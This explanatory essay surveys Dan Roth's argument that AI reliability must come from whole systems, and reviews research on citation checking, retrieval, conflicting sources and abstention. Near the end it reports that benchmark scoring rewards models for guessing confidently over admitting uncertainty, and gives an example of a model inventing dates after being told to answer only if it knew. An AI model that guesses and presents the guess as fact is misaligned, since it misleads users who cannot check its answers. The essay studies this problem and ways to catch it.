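# Dan Roth on the Reliability, Factuality and Trustworthiness of Generative AI

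## Dan Roth's case that reliability belongs to the whole system

Dan Roth is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and Chief AI Scientist at Oracle, a database and cloud computing company. He works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. He argues that a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next) cannot by itself reliably support important decisions. He thinks reliability has to come from the whole system, which includes the model, the databases it reads, the programs it calls and the checks on its output.

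Roth spent about twenty years at the University of Illinois before he moved to Penn. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Dan Roth* biography, he was also a vice president at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, until June 2024, and led the scientific work on Amazon's first generative AI products. These included the Titan models, the assistant Amazon Q, and Bedrock, a service through which companies use AI models. His interest in reasoning predates these products. In Underline's *Dan Roth* profile, he describes a career spent on learning, inference and how they interact. The citation for his 2017 John McCarthy Award lists reasoning alongside machine learning and language understanding.

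Amazon and Oracle both sell the kind of system he recommends. In April 2023, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, published a conversation with Roth on All Things Distributed, titled *Demystifying LLMs with Amazon distinguished scientists*. His introduction presented the weaknesses of language models as opportunities for add-ons and invited readers to imagine the AWS catalog "only a conversation away". Another Amazon vice president, Byron Cook, called hallucination fundamental to how these models work in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic* (2025). At Oracle, Loaiza and Colgan wrote in *Announcing: Oracle Deep Trust AI architecture* (2026) that trustworthy AI takes "more than better models and stronger guardrails". They proposed building trust into the data and application layers, for which Oracle sells products. One workflow in Oracle's *Build an Agentic, High-Fidelity,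 Conversational AI Framework*, which has the stated aim of "near-zero hallucinations", first looks for a previously validated database query and generates a new one only when it finds no match.

None of this counts against the argument itself, but it is a reason to rely more on experiments than on general statements from people in the business. Roth also shares credit for the experiments with his co-authors. Cognitive Computation Group's *Summer Interns, 2025!* (2025), a post on his research group's blog, lists ten authors for one paper on model uncertainty, and Cognitive Computation Group's *CCG Papers at ACL and ICML* (2026) lists five for a paper on getting models to say "I don't know". These papers provide evidence about models, but his co-authors may not share his opinions about what that evidence means.

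### The basic terms

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant for last year's revenue. A draft memo lists it as $40 million, but the correct figure, in the audited accounts, is $38 million. If the assistant finds the memo and answers "$40 million", its answer is factually consistent, because it agrees with the source text, but it is not factual, because it is false. The answer "$38 million" would be factual but inconsistent with the memo.

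Attribution means linking a claim to a source that is meant to support it. If the assistant answers "$38 million" and links to the memo, the claim is true but the attribution is bad, because the memo gives a different number. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. An answer of $45 million, which appears in no document, is a clear example. The $40 million answer also fits the definition because it is false, but the assistant read its source correctly and the error is in the memo. The two errors need different fixes, since checking the answer against the memo would catch the $45 million but not the $40 million.

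The assistant in this example uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it fetches documents and then answers from them. In closed-book question answering, a model answers only from what it learned in training.

### What Roth said between 2023 and 2026

In the 2023 conversation, Vogels asked Roth what language models do badly. Roth named aggregation (such as counting or totaling over many items), logical operations, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. As an example of spatial reasoning, he described going straight, then turning left three times, and asked where you would be. He said a three-year-old would know but a language model would not, because it lacks grounding, a connection between words and the physical world. In arithmetic, models could write a suitable mathematical expression but "cannot do the math", so engineers would have to give them calculators. When Vogels asked whether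 these problems would be solved over time, Roth replied, "I think they will be solved."

That list describes the models of early 2023, and later models do far better on most of it. The remedy has stayed relevant longer. The other guest, Sudipta Sengupta, then predicted that models would call outside programs for whatever they could not do themselves, and he credited Roth with the calculator example.

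A year later Roth sounded less hopeful. In the University of Pennsylvania's abstract for his April 2024 talk, *Reasoning Myths about Language Models*, he wrote that fluent text had led many people to confuse generating language with understanding it and with reasoning about the world. Robust support for high-level decisions, including those that involve "truthfulness", was "still beyond our capabilities". He attributed this partly to the nature of the tasks. Most are sparse, so there are few examples of each to learn from. They often require grounding, and they may depend on new kinds of supervision signal, the feedback from which a model learns. He proposed using language models as orchestrators that coordinate other models, applications and services.

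His lecture titles then kept changing by a word or two. Rutgers University's *On The Myths of Reasoning Language Models* (2025) announced a talk for February of that year, and Roth (2025), in *On Reasoning LLMs*, a talk at the data mining conference KDD, added "merits" to the myths. By November 2025 the title also included retrieval. The abstract in the University of Edinburgh's *CDT in NLP Distinguished Lecture Series* (2025) repeats much of the 2024 text but softens its description of reliable decision support from beyond our capabilities to "still difficult". It also adds that the difficulty has "fundamental reasons", ranging from computational complexity to the way data is organized "in the wild", and that these are "here to stay". Duke Computer Science's *On Reasoning & Retrieving LLMs*, the abstract for a lecture in February 2026, keeps the phrase.

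The 2024 reasons were mostly about learning, and better training might conceivably remove them. The newer reasons concern the tasks and the data. Computational complexity is the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Suppose a company must choose which of 30 projects to fund, where some projects depend on others and some exclude each other. There are 2³⁰ possible selections, a little over a billion, and each additional project doubles the number. Training a model on more text doesn't reduce that number. It also doesn't correct a company's records, in which two departments may keep contradictory figures under column names that nobody understands.

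Roth's two statements, "will be solved" in 2023 and "here to stay" in 2025, seem to be about different things rather than a reversal. Vogels asked about problems that language models had, and the only remedy Roth had mentioned was a tool outside the model. The Edinburgh abstract is about the difficulty of supporting decisions at all, and it recommends "delegating responsibility to special purpose models and solvers", a solver being a program that computes an answer by fixed rules. Appen, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, interviewed Roth after he had joined Oracle. According to its summary, a language model alone cannot solve every class of reasoning problem, but an AI system can. So he probably expected systems to do the solving all along, although his 2023 answer was six words long and did not say what would do it. His later account of why the problems are hard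 is much more pessimistic about training, which does look like a change, at least of emphasis.

The complexity argument has a gap, however. A solver faces the same billion selections as a language model. Good solvers use shortcuts and often finish quickly, but for many problems of this kind nobody knows a method that is always fast. A solver's advantage is that it follows stated rules and often produces an answer that someone can check. Complexity is therefore a reason to distrust a model's quick guess, but a much weaker reason to expect the larger system to succeed.

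Adding components to a system also adds places where it can fail. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools. If an agent needs five steps to reach an answer, each step is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 90% of the time. For the whole system to be reliable, some components have to catch the mistakes of others.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a talk from the same month as the Edinburgh lecture, puts less weight on fundamental causes and traces hallucination to "standard training and evaluation incentives". Most benchmarks penalize a model for expressing uncertainty, so training toward a high score rewards guessing over declining to answer. If this is right, a change in scoring could remove a good share of false statements without adding new components around the model. It would not do much for the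 company with 30 projects and contradictory records. A model that admits it cannot work out the best selection is more honest than one that guesses, but the company still has no selection. Roth's argument is strongest for tasks like that one and weaker for simple questions of fact, where a well-trained model might just say that it does not know.

Some evidence from his own group supports the view that better models will not be enough. *MoNaCo*, a Cognitive Computation Group post about a 2026 benchmark of questions that draw on dozens of documents, reports that much stronger models still have trouble using retrieved material robustly, as weaker ones did. This finding covers only the models in one study, and "here to stay" is a much larger claim.

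### Failures that users cannot see

The Appen interview adds an idea that does not depend on complexity theory, which Appen's summary calls "visibility of failure". A model's wrong answer is obvious to a user who already knows the right one. But when an agent performs a financial analysis or combines material from several internal systems, the user may have no independent way to verify the result and may not notice an error.

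For example, suppose a manager asks an agent how much the firm's overdue customers owe. The agent takes invoices from one database and payment terms from another, and it reads a column of euro amounts as dollars. The total is wrong by perhaps ten percent but looks plausible, and the manager could discover the error only by redoing the work the agent was meant to save. The same manager would notice at once if the agent named the wrong city as the firm's headquarters. Everyday experience with a chatbot can therefore lead people to trust it too much or too little. The danger is that good answers to familiar questions build confidence in its answers to unfamiliar ones.

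Testers can score a system before release because they have the right answers, but nobody has those answers for the requests it handles in use. An agent that scores 98% on a good test and then handles 1,000 equally difficult requests a day will make about 20 mistakes a day, and nobody can tell from the score which responses are wrong. Appen's summary therefore still includes a role for offline benchmarks, but adds that deployed systems may also need runtime monitoring, which is verification that runs while the system is operating and can detect failures as they occur.

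Monitors have their own error rates, which the summary does not discuss. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. If the imaginary agent had a monitor that caught 80% of wrong answers and falsely flagged 5% of right ones, it would flag 16 of the 20 mistakes each day, along with 49 of the 980 correct answers. Recall would be 80%, but precision would be only about 25%. Staff would find that about three in four alarms were false, and four mistakes a day would still get through. Whether the monitor is worth paying for depends on how serious those mistakes are.

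Jeanine Sinanan-Singh, Appen's director of generative AI research and the other guest, spoke mainly about testing. She described Appen's approach as closer to falsification: researchers change the names or numbers in a problem and see whether the model still succeeds. A failure exposes brittle pattern matching, though passing doesn't prove that the model is reasoning. She also expects evaluation to focus more on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and data. Her forecast fits well with Roth's position, but it comes from a company that sells evaluations. Roth, in Appen's paraphrase, expects raw model size to matter less over time and builders to care more about consistency, cost, energy use and the ability to detect failures.

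### Whether reliability has to come first

People who make this kind of argument often add that businesses will not adopt generative AI widely until it is reliable. Shoham (2025), in *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, said that consumer adoption had broken records but the high cost of error had held back business use. Yoav Shoham co-founded the AI company AI21 Labs and claimed in his headline to have found "the missing puzzle piece", so he too had a commercial interest.

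This is wrong as a general claim about adoption. By October 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, even though nobody had solved hallucination. Some businesses did not wait for a solution either. Loaiza and Colgan, who have reason to stress the dangers, begin their 2026 announcement by saying that AI is rapidly becoming part of how businesses operate and increasingly takes actions on people's behalf.

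Reliability is still a condition for sensible use where errors are both harmful and hard to notice. Both qualities matter. A bad first draft of a birthday speech does little harm, and its author can see what is wrong with it. Faulty software can do a great deal of harm, but programmers can find many of the faults by running and testing it. The overdue invoices are worse on both counts, and so is a summary of a patient's records that leaves out an allergy, if the doctor relies on it instead of the records. Even in such cases, the condition concerns what a company ought to do. Companies can and do go ahead without meeting it, and when the failures are invisible, they may not find out for some time that they should have waited.

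Roth does not appear to state even the narrower claim as a prerequisite. In his abstracts, he says that reliable support for high-level decisions is hard, and he recommends using language models for what they do well and delegating the decisions elsewhere. This is advice about how to build systems, and it sets no threshold that a system must pass before anyone may use it. His career is consistent with this reading. When he told his Penn audience in April 2024 that this kind of decision support was beyond the field's capabilities, he was still a vice president at AWS, which was already selling the products whose science he had led.

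## Checking whether sources support an answer

One part of a system could catch the mistakes of others by comparing each answer with its sources. Roth and his co-authors tried this out in *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023). They had 524 experts in 32 fields write 2,177 questions that had come up in their work or that they were curious about. All the experts had a formal education in their field and at least three years' experience. Then 484 of them judged answers to their own questions. The answers came from six systems, five that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. These systems are long out of date, but the checking procedure is still useful.

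### The procedure, step by step

One of the legal questions was whether a court can ever consider illegally obtained evidence that points directly to a defendant's guilt. The researchers included an AI's answer to this question in their instructions to the experts. The AI answered no and quoted the US Supreme Court's decision in *James v. Illinois*. It also said the Court had "reaffirmed" this statement in *United States v. Havens*, and linked to two pages about that case.

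The first step is to split the answer into claims. *ExpertQA* counted each sentence as one claim, which gave about six per answer. This is crude because a sentence can contain several facts. For example, the sentence about *Havens* states both that the Court took this position in that case and that it did so after *James*.

Next, the expert decides whether the claim needs a citation. A sentence that merely restates the question doesn't. The experts thought only about a fifth of claims could do without one.

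The expert then compares the claim with its source. The linked page quotes the Court calling such evidence inadmissible "as substantive evidence of guilt", and the same passage contains the words "We reaffirm". A hurried reader could easily mark the claim as fully supported. The expert next judges whether the source is reliable, and it passes because it is a legal website that reproduces the Court's opinion.

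The last step is to judge whether the claim is true, and this one is false. The Court decided *Havens* in 1980 and *James* in 1990, so it cannot have reaffirmed *James* in *Havens*. A checker that looked only for matching language would miss the error, even though the dates appear on the linked pages.

### Three ways to produce citations

GPT-4 could write both an answer and the web addresses of its sources without looking anything up. The addresses looked sensible, such as nasa.gov for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the content of the pages had nothing to do with the claim.

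In another design, GPT-4 wrote the answer first and a search engine then looked for a source for each claim, so the sources played no role in producing the claims. Every claim got a citation, but the citation often supported only part of the claim or none of it.

The remaining design retrieved documents before writing. It more often gave complete support, but it gave no citation for 18% of the claims that needed one. Results also depended on where the system searched. When it searched a fixed collection of web pages, it answered a question about breast cancer with evidence from a blog comment. Google Search found much more reliable material.

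Experts nevertheless rated 87–89% of the answers that GPT-4 wrote without documents as useful, compared with 73–80% for Bing Chat and the systems that retrieved documents before answering. Usefulness ratings are therefore a poor guide to the quality of the citations.

Across all six systems, about 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims lacked full support. About 51% of medical claims cited sources that the experts did not rate as reliable. In many fields, however, experts judged more than 85% of the claims probably or definitely correct. Most of the badly supported claims were thus not false, but a doctor often could not have told this from the linked sources.

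Citations remained a problem for later research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report. *InfiAgent* (2026) reproduces results from a benchmark of these agents, where OpenAI's Deep Research scored 75% for citation accuracy and Perplexity's research agent scored 83%. An open-source agent from LangChain scored only 35% even though it used GPT-5, so a newer model does not guarantee good citations. The questions and scoring differ from those in *ExpertQA*, so these numbers don't measure progress since 2023.

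### Automatic checkers and their errors

The experts needed about 14 minutes per answer. At the study's pay of $15 an hour, each answer cost roughly $3.50, far too much for a system that handles thousands of requests a day. Malaviya and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of automatic checker against the experts' judgments.

The support checker was a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Its precision was .88, meaning that experts agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. Its recall was .38, meaning that it marked as supported only 38% of the claims that the experts considered supported.

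The checker made some of these rejections because it read the sources too literally. One claim recommended calcium carbonate, an alkaline compound, for making water less acidic. The source said only that alkalis do this, and the checker lacked the background knowledge of chemistry that the expert used to connect the two. Another claim listed two radiological signs of fetal death and cited a source for each. The checker rejected it even though the two sources together supported it.

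Tuning the checker on the experts' labels raised its recall to .91 but lowered its precision to .82. For every 100 truly supported claims, the tuned checker let through about 20 unsupported ones, compared with about 5 before tuning.

The tuned checker looks worse in a test from outside Roth's group. For *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) took claims from *ExpertQA* and made a test set that was half supported and half unsupported. They tuned the same model on a mixture of four datasets. After tuning, the share of unsupported claims it wrongly accepted rose from about 36% to 60%, and the share of supported claims it wrongly rejected fell from about 55% to 23%. So tuning had mainly made the model more likely to accept claims, whether or not they were supported. That raises the score on a dataset where most claims are supported, but it is little use to someone looking for unsupported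 ones.

The factuality checker broke each sentence into smaller claims, ran a Google search for each, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the claim was true. Its F1 score, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, was .915 on true claims and .119 on false ones. The checker missed most of the false claims, but its overall score was still .844 because most claims were true. The low score on false claims may be partly due to the labels, since the researchers counted claims as false when experts were unsure about them.

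The untuned support checker and the factuality checker thus made opposite errors. When a checker rejects a supported claim, somebody has to review it again, or the user loses a good sentence if the system deletes it. Accepting a false claim causes no trouble at first, but the error is harder to notice because the user has even less reason to doubt an answer that has passed a check. For a medical assistant, the many false alarms would probably be preferable, as long as the staff didn't tire of them and stop reading them.

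### Questions that need dozens of documents

All these checks depend on the system having found the right documents. Citation checks also cover only what an answer contains, so they cannot detect what it leaves out. MoNaCo, a benchmark that the Cognitive Computation Group released with several other institutions, tests systems on questions where omissions are a serious risk. One such question, whether left-wing parties in European countries are more likely to have female leaders than right-wing parties, requires evidence from 719 Wikipedia pages.

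Crowd workers wrote 1,315 such questions. The evidence for each covers 43 pages on average, although half need 12 or fewer. Trained workers split each question into simple steps, and others answered about 90,000 intermediate questions by hand. A program then combined their answers, so no single worker had to research a question that needed 719 pages of evidence.

Fifteen models first answered from memory. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 61.2% and perfect answers to 38.7% of the questions. Omissions were a large part of the problem. In a separate test, GPT-4o produced the lists that the intermediate questions called for. When the correct list had between 101 and 500 entries, about 80% of the entries it gave were right, but it gave only 28% of the correct entries. Even if every correct entry passed a citation check, the list would still be badly incomplete.

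The researchers then gave documents to two of the models. The table shows their F1 scores in percent.

| Model | No documents | Basic search | All the right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 37.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 47.7 | 35.1 | 58.8 |

When given all the right evidence, both models improved by about ten points but still fell well short. They had trouble combining the facts, which better search would not fix. With the basic keyword search engine, both models scored about 12 points lower than with no search at all, even though they were instructed to ignore irrelevant documents. The search engine supplied only 20 passages or tables per question, too few for many questions, but missing evidence would explain only a lack of improvement. The search results must therefore have misled the models.

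The group based its remark that stronger models still struggle with retrieved material on these two models and a single round of keyword search. The researchers did not test agents that search, read and search again. The *MoNaCo Leaderboard* doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it covers answers from memory and its leading models all date from 2025.

*LifeSearch* (2026), a more recent and different test, gave research agents 203 tasks and scored them by the share of each task's requirements they met, weighted by importance. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 63.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 56.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 50% on 41 of the tasks. Much better models and repeated searching have evidently not made this kind of work dependable, although neither score can be compared directly with MoNaCo's.

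### Sources that disagree

A system can also find relevant documents that contradict each other. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took factual questions with a single correct answer and looked at up to ten Google results for each. For 25% of the questions, human annotators found more than one answer in the results. For example, the results for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album suggested 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

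GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the expected answer to 54% of the questions without a conflict but only 43% of those with one. Some of that gap may arise because the disputed questions are harder anyway. The annotators usually chose the answer that most sources gave, but telling GPT-4o-mini to do the same did not help, nor did keeping only results from trusted sources. Training a smaller model, Phi-3, on the annotators' explanations of their choices did raise its score on disputed questions, from 44% to 47%.

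Many automatic checkers would miss such a conflict because they accept a claim if any document supports it. A later method, described in *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), compares each claim with each document separately and flags claims that some documents support and others contradict. It had a precision of .98 and a recall of .90 on a test set of 2,293 examples. The method requires a lot of computation, since ten claims and ten documents take a hundred comparisons.

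The researchers then gave GPT-5.4-Mini conflicting documents on 100 contentious topics and asked for a short report on each. About 51% of the claims in its reports conflicted with at least one document. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention disagreements lowered this only to 50%. Part of this rate may come from how it was measured, because the checker can split a fair sentence such as "one study found a benefit and another found none" into two one-sided claims.

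Telling a model about the conflicts it had overlooked worked better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retried 221 multiple-choice questions where the method had detected a conflict. It corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. Another question in the study asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal, but it changed its answer because several documents said that chewing it was illegal too. The method leaves out the step of judging the source, which looked routine in the legal example. It counts all documents equally, so a few wrong ones can outweigh a right one.

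### Errors in long texts

A single long document can also be hard to check. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) started with expert summaries of book chapters averaging about 5,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They had GPT-4o put errors into about half of the summaries by adding an invented sentence or rewriting one to contradict the original. Their detector cut each chapter and summary into pieces, processed the pieces separately, and learned which ones mattered for spotting an error.

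The detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on damaged and intact summaries, was 67%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o-mini and 50% for guessing. With these long sources, a method that split each summary into claims and checked them one by one reached 54%, worse than asking the same model about the whole summary.

Even the 67% deserves some caution. The paper also reports a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 73%. About 52% of the test summaries were damaged, so flagging all of them would have achieved nearly the same precision. Given that share, the reported precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 54%, so they cannot describe the same decisions as the 67%. The detector was about 20 times faster than GPT-4o-mini but not yet accurate enough to rely on.

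### Why company data is harder to search

Most of these experiments used Wikipedia, published books or the open web. In the interview with Appen, Roth explained why a company's own data is harder. People rarely phrase a request the way the data represents the answer. Tables have cryptic column names, important facts are in figures, and the evidence for one answer may be spread over several sources that contradict each other.

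His remedy is to add descriptions, summaries and likely questions to the data before anyone searches it. The agent would be slower and more expensive if it had to do this work during each request. *EnrichIndex* (Chen, Wolfson and colleagues, 2025), which Roth co-wrote, tested the idea. GPT-4o-mini wrote a summary of each table or document, a statement of its purpose, and 20 questions with answers. The search engine then compared a user's request with the original and each addition, and ranked items by a weighted sum of the four similarity scores.

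In one example, a user asked about the latest traded value of a stock. The answer was in a table called SECURITY, but the user mentioned none of its column names, and an ordinary search engine ranked the table 36th. With the new descriptions, which mentioned trading and financial assets, the table rose to second.

The share of needed tables that appeared in the top ten results rose from 51.2% to 59.1% across three collections of database tables and seven search methods. The gains were much smaller for technical documents (18.0% to 19.6%), and plain keyword search got slightly worse on them. This pattern fits Roth's explanation, since tables contain the least text in ordinary language for a search engine to match. About four in ten of the needed tables were still missing from the top ten, and after finding a table, a model has to write a database query for it.

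The descriptions can also be wrong, because the model that writes them has to guess what a cryptic column means. In the earlier overdue invoices example, an agent read euro amounts as dollars. If nothing in the table indicates the currency, GPT-4o-mini can't determine it either, so somebody at the company has to write it down.

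## Deciding when a model should say it does not know

A model may have no sources to check its answer against, for example because it runs on a phone without a connection or because privacy rules prevent it from using a search engine. In this closed-book setting, a system can use only the model's own behavior to estimate whether an answer is wrong. If the answer seems wrong, the system can withhold it and reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention.

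Models often stand by their wrong answers when given the easiest test, which is to ask whether they are sure. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, which Roth co-wrote, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead check whether a model's answer changes when the question is asked differently. They assume that a model that knows a fact will usually give the same answer each time, while a guess is likely to change.

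### Asking the same thing in two ways

Their method, disagreement-based abstention, starts by asking the model a question directly. One of their examples is "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" Suppose the model answers "the Netherlands".

The system then asks the question again as three sub-questions: which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which of those cities is furthest north. Each step uses the previous answer. If the model lists the six countries that founded the European Economic Community in 1957, the northernmost capital is Berlin, slightly further north than Amsterdam, so the second answer is Germany. Another model compares the two answers and finds that they differ, so the system responds "I don't know". If the direct answer had also been Germany, the system would have given it.

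The sub-questions can go to the model all at once or one at a time. In the one-at-a-time version, the model receives the original question only after it has answered all the sub-questions. The abstention results below are for the all-at-once version.

A model can give two different answers even when it has the relevant knowledge, because the question may be ambiguous. In 1992, twelve countries signed the treaty that created the European Union, and if they count as the founders, the answer is Denmark. Madhwal and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from their tests, but users will ask them.

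### What the method caught

The researchers tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. Every question required several facts. Sub-questions made the weaker models much more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B answered 32% of the Bamboogle dataset correctly when asked directly and 59% with sub-questions. Sub-questions hardly helped GPT-5.1 or the two Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5.1 rose from 85% to 88% on Bamboogle but lost about a point on another dataset, CRAG. The researchers suggest that the strongest models already work through such steps without help.

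These models still contradicted themselves. GPT-5.1's two answers differed on 11% of Bamboogle questions and 35% of questions in MuSiQue, a harder dataset. When they differed, the direct answer was usually wrong. Looking for disagreement was better at catching wrong answers than asking "are you sure?" on Bamboogle, with an F1 score of .73 compared with .47, but worse on CRAG, with .53 compared with .66.

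The table converts GPT-5.1's results with disagreement-based abstention into approximate counts per 100 questions. Some rows are off by one because of rounding.

| Dataset | Wrong direct answers | Wrong answers withheld | Wrong answers still given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Mintaka | 14 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| HotpotQA | 26 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| FRAMES | 28 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
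| CRAG | 35 | 14 | 21 | 4 |
| MuSiQue | 46 | 27 | 19 | 9 |

The share of wrong answers among those the system gives matters most to a user. On Bamboogle, abstention lowered that share from 15% to about 6%. On CRAG, it fell only from 35% to about 26%, because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways and the method can't detect repeated errors.

Asking "are you sure?" caught some of these repeated errors. Withholding an answer whenever either test raised an alarm increased F1 on CRAG to .75 but lowered it on Bamboogle from .73 to .67, apparently because all the extra alarms on Bamboogle were false.

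F1 scores can also be misleading. The small model Qwen3-8B had an F1 of .93 on Bamboogle, compared with .73 for GPT-5.1. But 88% of Qwen3-8B's direct answers were wrong, so refusing every question would also have given it an F1 of about .93. On CRAG, refusing every question would have given GPT-5.1 an F1 of .52, almost the same as the .53 it got from looking for disagreement.

A measure called AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Ties count as half, so guessing scores .5. Disagreement scored .82 for Qwen3-8B on Bamboogle and .67 for GPT-5.1 on CRAG, so it helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones in both cases, though not much in the second.

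### Limits and costs

The researchers also tested whether asking the same question several times would work without sub-questions. They had each model answer seven times and abstain only if no answer appeared at least four times. On MuSiQue, this caught only 5% of GPT-5.1's errors. But four out of seven is a lenient standard. In a second analysis on three datasets, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1, which was six or seven matching answers. Repetition then beat disagreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average F1 of .67 against .61, but lost for three weaker models. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results favors repetition, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it leaves the advantage of sub-questions in doubt for the strongest models.

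The tests also used only sub-questions that the researchers had checked by hand, after a model drafted them or adapted them from existing ones. A deployed system would usually have to work without that check, and a badly split question could make it withhold a correct answer. In a separate trial, Qwen2.5-72B wrote usable sub-questions for 103 of 120 questions, but the researchers didn't repeat the main tests with them.

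The method used an average of 4,702 tokens per question, about 5.6 times as many as a direct answer, while asking "are you sure?" used about 1.3 times as many. When GPT-5.1's two answers disagreed, both were wrong in 67% of cases, only the answer from the sub-questions was right in 15%, and only the direct answer was right in 18%. Replacing the direct answer with the one from the sub-questions would therefore have made the system slightly less accurate, which is a good reason to abstain instead.

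### The reliability multiplier

Madhwal and colleagues also report a "reliability multiplier", which reached 50.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka. It is easy to conclude that an answer is 50 times likelier to be right when the model agrees with itself, but this is not what the number means. The formula is:

reliability multiplier = (right direct answers with agreement) ÷ (right direct answers with disagreement)

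The multiplier is calculated only from right answers. A model that agrees with itself on 98 of 100 questions, and is right half the time whether it agrees or not, would have 49 right answers with agreement and one with disagreement. Its multiplier would be 49, even though agreement is unrelated to accuracy.

Gemini was more likely to be right when its answers to a question agreed. They agreed on about 278 of Mintaka's 298 questions. A multiplier of 50 means that roughly 250 of those 278 answers were right, or 90%, compared with about 5 of the other 20, or 25%. By this calculation, an agreeing answer was between three and four times as likely to be right. Even that ratio may be too high, because the precision reported for the same test implies that nearly half of the disagreeing answers were right.

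### Five copies of one model

*Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that doesn't need verified sub-questions. Roth and his co-authors all worked at AWS when they developed it. The system writes several variants of a question and gives each to a separate copy of the same model, which the researchers call an agent. Some variants are paraphrases. Others ask about something else but require the same knowledge, such as "Which river runs through the northernmost capital of a founding EU member?"

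The agents then interact in pairs. Each one receives the question and answer of an agent that disagrees with it, and either keeps or changes its own answer to the original question. This continues until all the agents agree, their answers stop changing, or they reach a maximum number of rounds.

The more often an agent changes its answer, the less weight it gets in the final score. After *R* rounds, an agent that changed its answer *r* times has a weight proportional to *R* − *r* + 1. Suppose five agents talk for four rounds. Three answer Germany throughout, one switches once, to Germany, and one changes twice and ends with the Netherlands. Their weights are 5, 5, 5, 4 and 3, so Germany gets 19/22 of the total weight, or 86%.

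The system measures uncertainty as the entropy of these shares, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each answer's share. Entropy is zero when all agents agree and grows as the answers spread out. In the example, it is about 0.40 with natural logarithms. Under the stricter of the two rules the researchers tested, the system abstains when entropy is above 0.67, the value for a 60–40 split. It would therefore answer "Germany" here.

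Feng and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, both now old. The method's overall AUROC was .83 with Claude and .71 with Llama, compared with .79 and .69 for the best competing method. These gains are modest, but the counts for Claude are more encouraging. Per 100 questions, Claude answering normally got about 71 right and 17 wrong, and declined the rest. With five agents and the strict rule, it got 69 right and 9 wrong. Asking five varied questions without discussion also left about 9 wrong answers but only 56 right ones, so the discussion helped mainly by recovering answers that the model knew.

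The researchers also offer a proof that the agents' combined answer approaches what the model really believes. It assumes that the model knows the answer and that, apart from a limited number of bad rounds, discussion brings the agents closer to it on average. The proof therefore doesn't cover questions where the model doesn't know the answer. In a sample of 50 questions that the model definitely couldn't answer, the agents agreed on "I don't know" 54% of the time, failed to agree 36% of the time, and agreed on a wrong answer in the remaining 10%.

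*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if agents share similar biases, or discussion just amplifies the majority opinion, the extra computation may not improve the estimate. Copies of one model have much in common, and although varying the questions makes their errors less alike, it can't correct a false belief that all the copies have.

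### Why models guess in the first place

Both methods are meant to catch guesses after a model has made them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, addresses why models guess at all. It gives separate explanations for the two main stages of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper compares producing true statements with the easier task of sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. In simplified form, its main result is:

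error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − small corrections

The sorting test contains equal numbers of valid and invalid statements, so random guessing gets half of them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If it can't tell a stranger's real birthday from the 364 false ones, it will sort close to half the statements incorrectly, and nearly all the birthdays it generates for such people will be wrong. The paper also estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

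A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, so none of this makes hallucination inevitable. The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to reply this way when it is unsure. It often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the benchmark scoring mentioned earlier. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average. If the benchmark deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main existing benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention, because they think a few additional hallucination tests would not change what developers optimize for.

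In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The example suits Roth's methods well, because asking twice would have shown that the model was guessing.

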